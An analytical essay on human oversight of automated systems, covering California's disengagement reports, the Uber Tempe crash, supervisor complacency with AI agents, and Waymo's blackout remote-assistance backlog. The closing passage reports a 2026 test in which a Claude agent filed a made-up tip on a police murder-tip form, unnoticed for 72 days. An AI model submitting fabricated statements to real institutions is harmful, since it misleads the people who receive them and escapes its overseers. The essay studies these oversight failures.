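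The 80 per cent horizon is the better guide to how long employees will keep finding faults in everyday work. But a harmful project can be dangerous at a much lower success rate if an agent can try repeatedly without anyone noticing. With a 13 per cent chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is about 50 per cent. Six extra months is therefore the more prudent estimate for harmful projects.

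It is also uncertain how well companies will use the time. By OpenAI's count, contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77 per cent between January and September, a larger absolute increase than in any other research area it tracked. That is a substantial increase, but much smaller than the growth in agents' running time. OpenAI writes that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it "cannot assume" that progress in safety will keep pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

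Restricting a single model may delay research less than it seems to. In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, certain training experiments used 59 per cent less computing power on Astra-class models, but experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power.

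The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more hopeful. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving them the essential work between tasks that is hard to specify. He thinks this human bottleneck helps people stay in control, provided that the process has enough points for human oversight and that companies invest in understanding and controlling AI. He thinks this could change if AI systems ran the whole cycle of developing their successors.

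People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output in August. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and agents are already taking on some of the work that Narayanan expects people to keep. The researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers' edge in ideas would last.

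## California's disengagement reports: ten years of counting human takeovers

Records of how often people step in to help AI agents cover only a year or two. Self-driving cars have a much longer record, because in 2014 California began requiring companies that test them on its public roads to report human takeovers. Claims Journal (2020), an insurance news site, described the reports as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

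In most of these tests, a safety driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and takes over when necessary. A disengagement occurs when autonomous driving ends because the technology failed or the safety driver had to take over. People usually summarise the reports as miles per disengagement, the inverse of the intervention rate, so a higher number means fewer takeovers per mile.

### What counted, and who decided

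*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covers cases where the car detects a failure of its own technology or where safe operation "requires" the test driver to take immediate manual control. Each year, companies had to describe the circumstances of every disengagement, state whether the car or a person had initiated it, and list the miles each car had driven autonomously.

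Companies had a lot of discretion in interpreting the word "requires". Waymo (2016) told the state that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, but it reported 124 disengagements. If "many thousands" meant 5,000, that was about one in 40. Waymo's drivers took over whenever they had any doubt about safety, and sometimes just to give passengers a smoother ride. Engineers then replayed the takeovers in a simulator to predict what the car would have done without the driver, and used the results to help judge which takeovers mattered for safety.

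Waymo also decided how serious a fault had to be before the car handed over control. Between the 2015 and 2016 reports, its overall disengagement rate fell by 75 per cent. Disengagements that began when the car detected a failure fell by 89 per cent, from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles, but those in which the driver took over for safety fell by only 19 per cent, from 0.16 to 0.13. Most of the improvement therefore came from the car raising fewer alarms. Better hardware and software could explain that, but so could a less sensitive alarm, and the totals don't show which.

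Other companies used different criteria for which takeovers to report. Mercedes reported 1,167 disengagements in 2020, one for every 26 miles. Brad Templeton, in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, guessed that companies with more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to report only the takeovers that safety required. He also thought the public count created a bad incentive, because a company should want its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of danger, but cautious takeovers make its technology look worse. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic".

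The reports also left out most autonomous driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), a press release from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, lists the exclusions: private roads, other states, simulation, and systems that need constant human supervision, such as Tesla's. Companies also did not have to report disengagements while driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial use. In 2017, Waymo drove nearly 2 million autonomous miles nationwide, according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site. Only 352,545 miles, or 18 per cent, appeared in its California report.

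### Waymo's record

| Reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (14 months) | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | About 1.2 million | About 110 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | Over 1.4 million | Roughly 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | About 2.3 million | 292 | About 7,900 |
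| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

The 2018 figures come from Waymo (2019), and those for 2019 and 2020 from The Robot Report. Published figures for 2021 are inconsistent. A techyes news article gives 7,200 miles per disengagement, but also a rate of 0.126 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which is about 7,900 miles per disengagement. The 2025 figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which also reports that Waymo did better in 2025 than in 2024.

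Waymo's rate of disengagements per mile halved between 2017 and 2018, but the number of disengagements rose from 63 to about 110 because its cars drove more than three times as far.

### A trend that depends on the dates

From 2017 to 2020, Waymo's miles per disengagement grew 5.35-fold in 36 months, doubling about every 15 months. Other periods give very different answers.

| Period | Miles per disengagement | Doubling time |
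|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2016 | 1,244 to 5,128 | About 6 months |
| 2016 to 2017 | 5,128 to 5,596 | About 8 years |
| 2017 to 2020 | 5,596 to 29,945 | About 15 months |
| 2017 to 2025 | 5,596 to 19,234 | About 4½ years |
| 2020 to 2025 | 29,945 to 19,234 | None (a fall of 36 per cent) |
| 2021 to 2025 | About 7,900 to 19,234 | About 3 years |

An analyst who fitted a smooth curve to four years of data in early 2021 and extended it to 2025 would have forecast about 480,000 miles per disengagement, 25 times the actual figure. Extrapolating from Anthropic's four months of data on interventions per session risks the same mistake.

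Chance also affects these trends, because Waymo had only 21 disengagements in 2020, its best year. If its true disengagement rate had been the same in 2020 and 2025, the expected number for 2020 would have been about 31. A difference this large between the two years would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Waymo's worse results since 2020 may therefore be partly bad luck, but its true rate is unlikely to have improved much.

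Small counts can also put a company near the top of the table. IDTechEx, a market research firm, placed the Chinese company DiDi in the top three for 2021 because its cars had one disengagement in about 41,000 miles. With a single event, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7,400 to 1.6 million miles per disengagement. At the bottom of that range, DiDi's cars would have been no better than Waymo's in its bad year.

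Among other companies, Amazon's Zoox went from 1,627 miles per disengagement in 2020 to 60,682 in 2025, doubling about every year. Over the same period, Nuro, which supplies the driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, fell from 5,034 to 646. Zoox's 2025 figure is three times Waymo's, and Nuro's is one-thirtieth of it. These gaps are not a reliable measure of which cars drive better, because the companies chose their own routes and applied their own standards. The DMV also warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

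### How better cars can get worse results

Waymo attributed the sharp fall in 2021 to a new vehicle, a Jaguar. Templeton pointed out that Waymo had also shifted its testing from Silicon Valley to San Francisco, where driving is much more complex. Both changes came at once, so their separate effects cannot be determined from the figures. Cruise, then a rival company, had long tested in San Francisco and improved from about 30,000 miles per disengagement to 40,000 that year, so testing there does not by itself guarantee a poor result.

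In 2019 Waymo presented its falling disengagement rate as a sign that its cars were improving, but added that new territory and new skills would bring more disengagements. Two years later it wrote that the rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance", because its tests covered different vehicles, software and places. Waymo had the best figure in California when it made this objection, so it was not criticising a measure that made it look bad.

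The measure can also get worse when a company moves its easiest driving out of testing. Suppose a car goes 50,000 miles between disengagements on easy routes and 5,000 on hard ones. If 80 per cent of its test miles are easy, the overall figure is

1 ÷ (0.8/50,000 + 0.2/5,000) ≈ 17,900 miles.

The car then becomes twice as good on both kinds of route. The company starts a driverless service on the easy ones, so easy miles make up only 20 per cent of the test programme. The overall figure falls by almost a third, to about 12,200. OpenAI's success rates have the same weakness.

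Waymo's driverless service expanded greatly while its test results stalled. It opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites company figures showing that driverless travel in San Francisco grew from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, with another 5 million in Los Angeles that year. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) puts all companies' test driving in the state at 4.5 million miles in the year to November 2024, half the previous year's total. Waymo's driverless cars therefore covered about four times as many miles in California as every company's test cars combined.

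The growth has continued. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The disengagement figures showed no progress between 2020 and 2025, even though Waymo's cars began carrying the Californian public without a driver during those years.

These cars have no safety driver, so there are no such takeovers to count. People still help through remote assistance, where staff answer queries from the cars. Answering a query does not end autonomous driving, so it would not count as a disengagement even if the rule covered deployed service. As with auto mode in Claude Code, one kind of intervention disappeared because the arrangement changed.

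Removing the safety driver also removed a direct way to intervene. In 2016, Waymo's drivers took an average of 0.9 seconds to assume control after the car signalled a failure. A company can do without that driver only when the car rarely needs one, so people lost this means of control because the technology improved. The optimistic argument about AI agents overlooks this effect. A company can still stop its cars remotely, but that is a different safeguard and needs its own tests.

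### California drops the count

The California DMV ended disengagement reporting because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports mixed serious failures with cautious or routine takeovers and so "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department also feared that a broad requirement would burden companies, some of which had asked for a narrower measure.

The DMV now describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". That description is questionable, because the rule's definition was limited to technical failures and takeovers required for safety. Waymo's 2016 report quotes an earlier DMV explanation that the definition was meant to keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". A better criticism of the old rule is that it left each company to decide which takeovers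 were routine.

The state approved and adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They are therefore final, although some parts take effect later than others. Companies must now report several kinds of event:

- system failures, meaning malfunctions that stop the car from driving reliably and lead a test driver to take over
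- immobilisations, in which a driverless car gets stuck
- hard braking
- crashes, along with the miles driven in both testing and deployed service

For test cars on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour, the February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by 3 metres per second or more while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A sensor can measure that, so a company has much less freedom to decide what counts.

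The new measure of system failures is narrower than the old one and may leave out some useful information. In 2016, 30 of Waymo's 124 disengagements followed an "unwanted maneuver" by the car, and six followed a wrong prediction of what another road user would do. It is unclear whether a company must report a malfunction when a car misjudges a cyclist while all its parts are working normally. The braking and crash reports would include some of these mistakes, but probably not those that a safety driver corrects early and gently.

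Other parts of the rules deal with control directly. Companies must answer calls from police and fire crews within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the car manually. When local officials close off an emergency area, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. These requirements apply no matter how rarely the cars need help, so they do not weaken as the technology improves. An inspector can test compliance on an ordinary day by closing a street and timing the response.

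### What a clean record can prove

Even a perfect count of takeovers would reveal little about the rarest and worst outcomes. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. It starts from the US traffic death rate at the time, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

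If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the cars are no worse than people, the distance must be long enough that cars exactly as dangerous as people would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death. This gives

*n* = ln 20 ÷ *r* ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

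One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

Waymo drove 3.35 million test miles in California in 2025, and at that pace 275 million miles would take 82 years. Cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a 69 per cent chance of completing a year of testing at that pace without killing anyone. Safety drivers would prevent some deaths, which makes a test record without deaths even weaker evidence of how the cars would drive without them.

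The same calculation applies to more common events. California's new rules require at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company can test ordinary cars without one. If a car completed that distance with no takeovers, its true takeover rate could still be as high as one per 16,700 miles (50,000 ÷ 3). Perhaps for this reason, the state also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. Similarly, an AI agent that completed 3,000 tasks without a disaster could still have a true rate as high as one disaster per 1,000 tasks.

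The formula also assumes the risk stays constant. A company that changes its software every few weeks is adding up miles driven by different systems, so it has to argue that each new version is at least as safe as the last.

### Crashes on driverless miles

As driverless service has expanded, researchers have been able to count crashes that happen with nobody at the wheel, which is a more direct measure than counting takeovers. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But its summary combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show whether any crashes over those miles were fatal.

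Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. With so few crashes, Waymo's true average could be as high as nine, still about 85 per cent below the human figure. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes causing any injury, 82 per cent fewer than the 1,024 expected of human drivers. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report, so it may have missed a few, but it would need to have missed dozens to close the gap.

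These are a company's figures about its own product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, made a separate comparison. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Teoh and two colleagues therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

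By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Their rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the cars drove few miles. The judgements were partly subjective and Waymo supplied the mileage, but the conclusion agrees with the company's own.

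Teoh and colleagues also found no reports of fatal crashes involving any company's highly automated cars in that period. By Kalra and Paddock's method, 50 million miles without a death is compatible with a death rate up to 5.5 times that of human drivers. The evidence that these cars have fewer ordinary crashes is therefore much stronger than the evidence about deaths.

The crash data also suggest that disengagements greatly overstated how often Waymo's test cars were about to have a serious crash. Waymo's driverless cars had one crash serious enough to report to the police about every 780,000 miles, while its test cars had a disengagement every 19,234 miles in 2025. If test driving was no harder than driverless service, only about one disengagement in 40 would have prevented such a crash. Test driving was probably harder, so the true share may be higher, but most disengagements were probably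 still precautions.

Crash rates also have gaps. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. California's requirement to report miles in deployed service should fix this within the state. A rate per mile also works best for crashes that happen one at a time. Thousands of cars running the same software can all hit the same problem on the same evening, and an average over millions of ordinary miles is poor evidence of what would happen then.

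## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Waymo blackout of 2025: when human backup failed

Takeover counts and crash rates measure how well self-driving cars drive, but not how well people respond when a car needs help. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the person responsible for stepping in was in the car but looking at her phone. During the 2025 blackout in San Francisco, the people responsible for helping Waymo's cars were answering requests, but too many cars needed help at once.

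### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A safety driver was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the driver. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

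| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 miles per hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path | Still looking down |
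| 1.5 | The classification changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The classification changes to "bicycle", directly in the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control, at 39 miles per hour | Starts to steer left |

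The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane.

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the system's occasional false alarms from making the car brake violently. It relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies. But no sound warned her when the delay began, and the alert that followed came a fifth of a second before the impact. Earlier in the same trip, she had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging.

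Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path. In the other three, it would have cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour.

The driver was streaming a television show. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

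The board named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. Other factors were the woman's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

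Uber arguably shared responsibility for the crash with the driver, who broke its ban on phones. The company's infrequent checks of its camera recordings had already caught 18 other drivers doing the same in less than a year. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behaviour. Uber then made the job harder by giving both tasks to a single driver, which allowed it to run more cars.

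The driver also had little reason to expect trouble. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. This good record made it easier for her to stop watching, even though Uber's engineers relied on her to make up for the software's weaknesses.

### Why rare failures are harder to catch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 35 years before the crash. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators monitor automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they then leave operators with whatever the designers could not automate. That work is likely to include the hardest cases.

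Automation also takes away what the operator needs to handle those cases, starting with attention. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

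Operators also lose skill because they no longer practise, and they lose track of what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state, but someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for that. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

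A better self-driving system can be more dangerous if its safety driver comes to rely on it and catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test car makes 100 serious mistakes in 100,000 miles and its safety driver catches 99 per cent of them, so one gets through. A later version makes only 10 mistakes over the same distance, but the driver has grown used to a reliable car and catches only 80 per cent, so two get through. Miles per disengagement would rise from about 1,000 to 12,500, because the driver takes over 8 times instead of 99, even though the car has become twice as dangerous.

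The result depends on how quickly the driver's attention declines. In this example, mistakes become ten times rarer, but the share the driver misses grows twentyfold, from 1 to 20 per cent. If the driver still caught 95 per cent of the better car's mistakes, only half a mistake would get through on average, and the better car would also be safer.

The NTSB cites evidence that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails, and lists signs of complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The Tempe crash is weaker evidence for this because it is a single case. Mackworth's half-hour limit does not explain the crash, since the driver was looking at her phone from the start of the trip. But his experiments suggest that a conscientious driver would not have fully solved Uber's problem.

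Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators. She recommends regular practice, on a simulator or by running the process by hand for part of each shift. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thinks the system should not be built.

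After the crash, Uber made changes that partly followed this advice. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and went back to two people per car. It also installed cameras that alert drivers who look away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The cameras check whether the driver is ready to intervene, which a count of takeovers does not show.

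### From safety drivers to people supervising AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that people who supervise agents gradually lose the abilities that supervision requires.

In their account, someone who uses an agent has two jobs: getting the work done and checking that the agent does it safely. Checking requires following a fast stream of plans, commands and results while approving one request after another. Users tire and stop reading what they approve. Over time, they also do less of the work themselves and become worse at judging it. Some experienced programmers already take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

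Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents, so if tired users approve whatever is easy to read, training could favour confident, simplified summaries. That would make careful checking even less likely. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

The comparison with safety drivers holds only in part. An agent waiting for approval can usually wait an hour while its supervisor reads the code, whereas the Tempe driver had a few seconds. Programmers can also undo most of an agent's mistakes. A safety driver has too little to do, while someone using a coding agent may face dozens of requests in an afternoon. But dangerous events are rare in both jobs, and the result is much the same whether a supervisor misses one because nothing has happened for an hour or because the previous 50 requests were harmless.

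The best evidence that attention declines in this setting is the Anthropic experiment described earlier, in which paid testers refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. The share of dangerous commands they let through rose from 83 to 95 per cent. That is an increase of about 14 per cent, which an agent could offset by proposing dangerous commands 13 per cent less often. The effect was limited because complacency does the most damage when people start out good at catching mistakes, and these testers missed most dangerous commands from the start.

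The evidence in Mitchell and colleagues is less direct. It is a position paper that reports no new experiment, and much of its support comes from research on older kinds of automation, studies of chatbots and programmers' descriptions of their own boredom. One study it cites found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model's help. That may be relevant to writing with AI, but it is far from enough to show that people who supervise agents miss more errors.

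Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the work is under way. They add that many users already report trouble staying attentive, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt.

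The first reply is the strongest. Reports of trouble now do not show that the trouble will last, and people have adapted to agents in some ways: experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps individually and interrupt more often. But adapting to a tool can also mean learning to trust it, which is how people become complacent. The NTSB found inattention and overreliance on automation in crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, when drivers had already been using automated features for years.

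Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that do not depend on people trying harder. They include enforced breaks, regular work without AI, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. Another is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. If a reviewer misses 6 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is probably near 70 per cent, which nobody could work out by counting ordinary interventions.

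Bainbridge warned that artificially adding computer failures would make operators distrust the system. Planted errors might make reviewers distrust it too. Telling reviewers that some errors are tests, and identifying each one afterwards, should reduce that problem. But reviewers may then get good at spotting the kinds of error testers think to plant, while real failures take other forms.

### The San Francisco blackout

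On the evening of 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's own account of the evening, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike". This created a backlog that delayed answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

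Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes in Waymo's data, about one for every four or five dark signals crossed. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the figure as more than 1,500 cars. If the data count stoppages, there may have been fewer cars, since one car could stop at several junctions.

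Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a January conference held by California's transport regulator, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, later said that at least three cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

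The city's emergency dispatchers also had trouble getting through to Waymo. They made 31 calls to the company's hotline for police and fire crews, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. California's new rules require an answer within 30 seconds.

Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed its cars to pull over, but this did not work for all of them. A spokesperson told KQED that roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and that emergency crews moved two themselves. The cars stopped in uncertain situations, as Waymo had designed them to. But people could not reliably move the stopped cars out of the way in time, which is the kind of control that matters when a street is blocked.

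Stopping is usually a safe response, but it is much less safe when hundreds of cars do it on the same streets. The blackout was severe enough that the city advised people to stay at home, but power cuts are foreseeable. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". On this view, the cars did what their designers intended, and Waymo had not arranged for enough help to reach them.

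Other causes may have contributed. The blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been unable to reach an assistant. Waymo's account does not mention this. Smith, a law scholar, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars may have rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests made the delays worse. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free them in a particular order. He labels these explanations speculation.

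### How a low average hides a queue

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Each assistant answers a request from one car and then becomes available to the next. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

Waymo gave more detail in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, part of a set of company letters that begins with one from the self-driving truck company Aurora (2026). Waymo wrote that the average time between a car's request and the answer is "a matter of seconds", that cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers, and that requests per mile have fallen. But it did not disclose how often its cars ask for help, and neither did the other six companies Markey questioned, according to *Remote Back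 Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

A short average wait is little comfort, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company has 500 cars and 20 assistants, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour, so about eight requests arrive each minute and the assistants are busy only about a fifth of the time. If the cars' requests are independent of one another, more than 40 will practically never arrive in the same minute.

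Then the power fails and all 500 cars ask at once. The last car waits

500 ÷ 40 = 12.5 minutes,

and the average car waits more than six. Yet the day's statistics still look good. The cars make about 12,000 requests on an ordinary day, so the blackout adds only 4 per cent. Even counting the ordinary requests that get stuck in the queue, the average wait over the whole day is about 20 seconds.

The size of the spike depends on how many cars have the same problem at once, not on how often they ask for help on a normal day. Suppose better software halves each car's requests on a normal day, and the company doubles its fleet to 1,000 while keeping the same 20 assistants. Their normal workload stays the same. But if a blackout still makes every car ask for help, the last one now waits 25 minutes.

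In the illustration, each car requests help only once. If cars request it again at the next dark signal, requests may keep arriving faster than people can answer them. When 60 arrive each minute and people answer 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one will take half an hour to reach an assistant.

At the same assumed 30 seconds per answer, Waymo's 70 assistants could answer 140 requests a minute, so 1,600 simultaneous requests would take about 11 minutes to clear. This estimate is rough because the staffing figure dates from two months after the blackout, the assistants also serve other cities, and each handles only the types of request they have qualified for. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders cannot compare the estimate with what happened.

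Oversight capacity is therefore adequate only if it covers the worst moments, when many systems need human help at once for the same reason. This could happen with AI agents too. If a company runs hundreds of agents that depend on one database, a database fault may make them all stop and ask for help within a minute. Stopped agents rarely obstruct emergency vehicles, as stopped cars can, but a supervisor who suddenly receives 300 requests will be tempted to approve them in bulk.

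### Asking people less often

Waymo's main remedy was a fleet-wide software update that alerts cars to regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", with fewer requests for confirmation. Waymo says it introduced these requests out of caution early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its present scale. According to KQED, a Waymo manager said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had added.

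Fewer requests shorten the queue, but they also mean that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. The value of those checks depends on how often they catch a mistake. Suppose each of the 7,000 crossings had required confirmation, and assistants would have corrected the car once in every 1,000. Removing the check would have let seven mistakes through while avoiding many of the nearly 1,600 long stoppages. That might be worthwhile if the mistakes were minor, but not if one of them put a car in the path of a bus. Waymo has not published the correction rate, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real figures.

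The human check may catch few mistakes. If cars resolve most requests before anyone answers, people cannot be preventing many mistakes in those cases. Remote assistants also make mistakes. Senator Edward J. Markey's office describes an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Waymo and its competitors had assured the senator that their cars can reject bad advice, but this car followed it.

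The main reason to keep some human check is that the cars can share a software error. If the updated software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, every car in the fleet may make the same mistake at such junctions on the same night. Assistants who confirmed even a small sample of crossings would have a chance to notice the pattern.

The update should also lower the number of requests per mile, partly just by changing when the cars ask, as with auto-approval in Claude Code. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the assistants would then get less practice with dark signals, and the questions that still reached them would tend to be harder.

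A company can keep the check by limiting the number of cars instead. In a letter published alongside Aurora's, Zoox writes that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. This protects against a gradual rise in requests, but it helps less when the power fails across a third of a city, because the cars are already on the road.

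The company in the illustration could instead hire for the worst case. To answer 500 simultaneous requests within two minutes, it would need 125 assistants, although about four are busy at any moment on an ordinary day. Most of them would spend nearly all their time waiting. Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, they would receive a request when a car needed help. But they would need regular drills to stay ready, and the company would have to keep paying people who looked unnecessary in its daily figures.

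## Agent incidents of 2026 that people noticed late

People noticed Waymo's stalled cars quickly because they stood in the street, but an AI agent's mistake may leave only a log entry that nobody reads for months. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had affected real people or organisations, and in many of these cases nobody stepped in until long after the agent had finished.

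### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's form as someone who might have information about a case.

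According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Claude was not allowed to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive" during the test. The rules did not mention made-up witness statements.

The tip did little harm, because the police department's system marked it as spam and no officer read it. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company ended the test that day and added a check for future tests, but did not tell the police until 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review.

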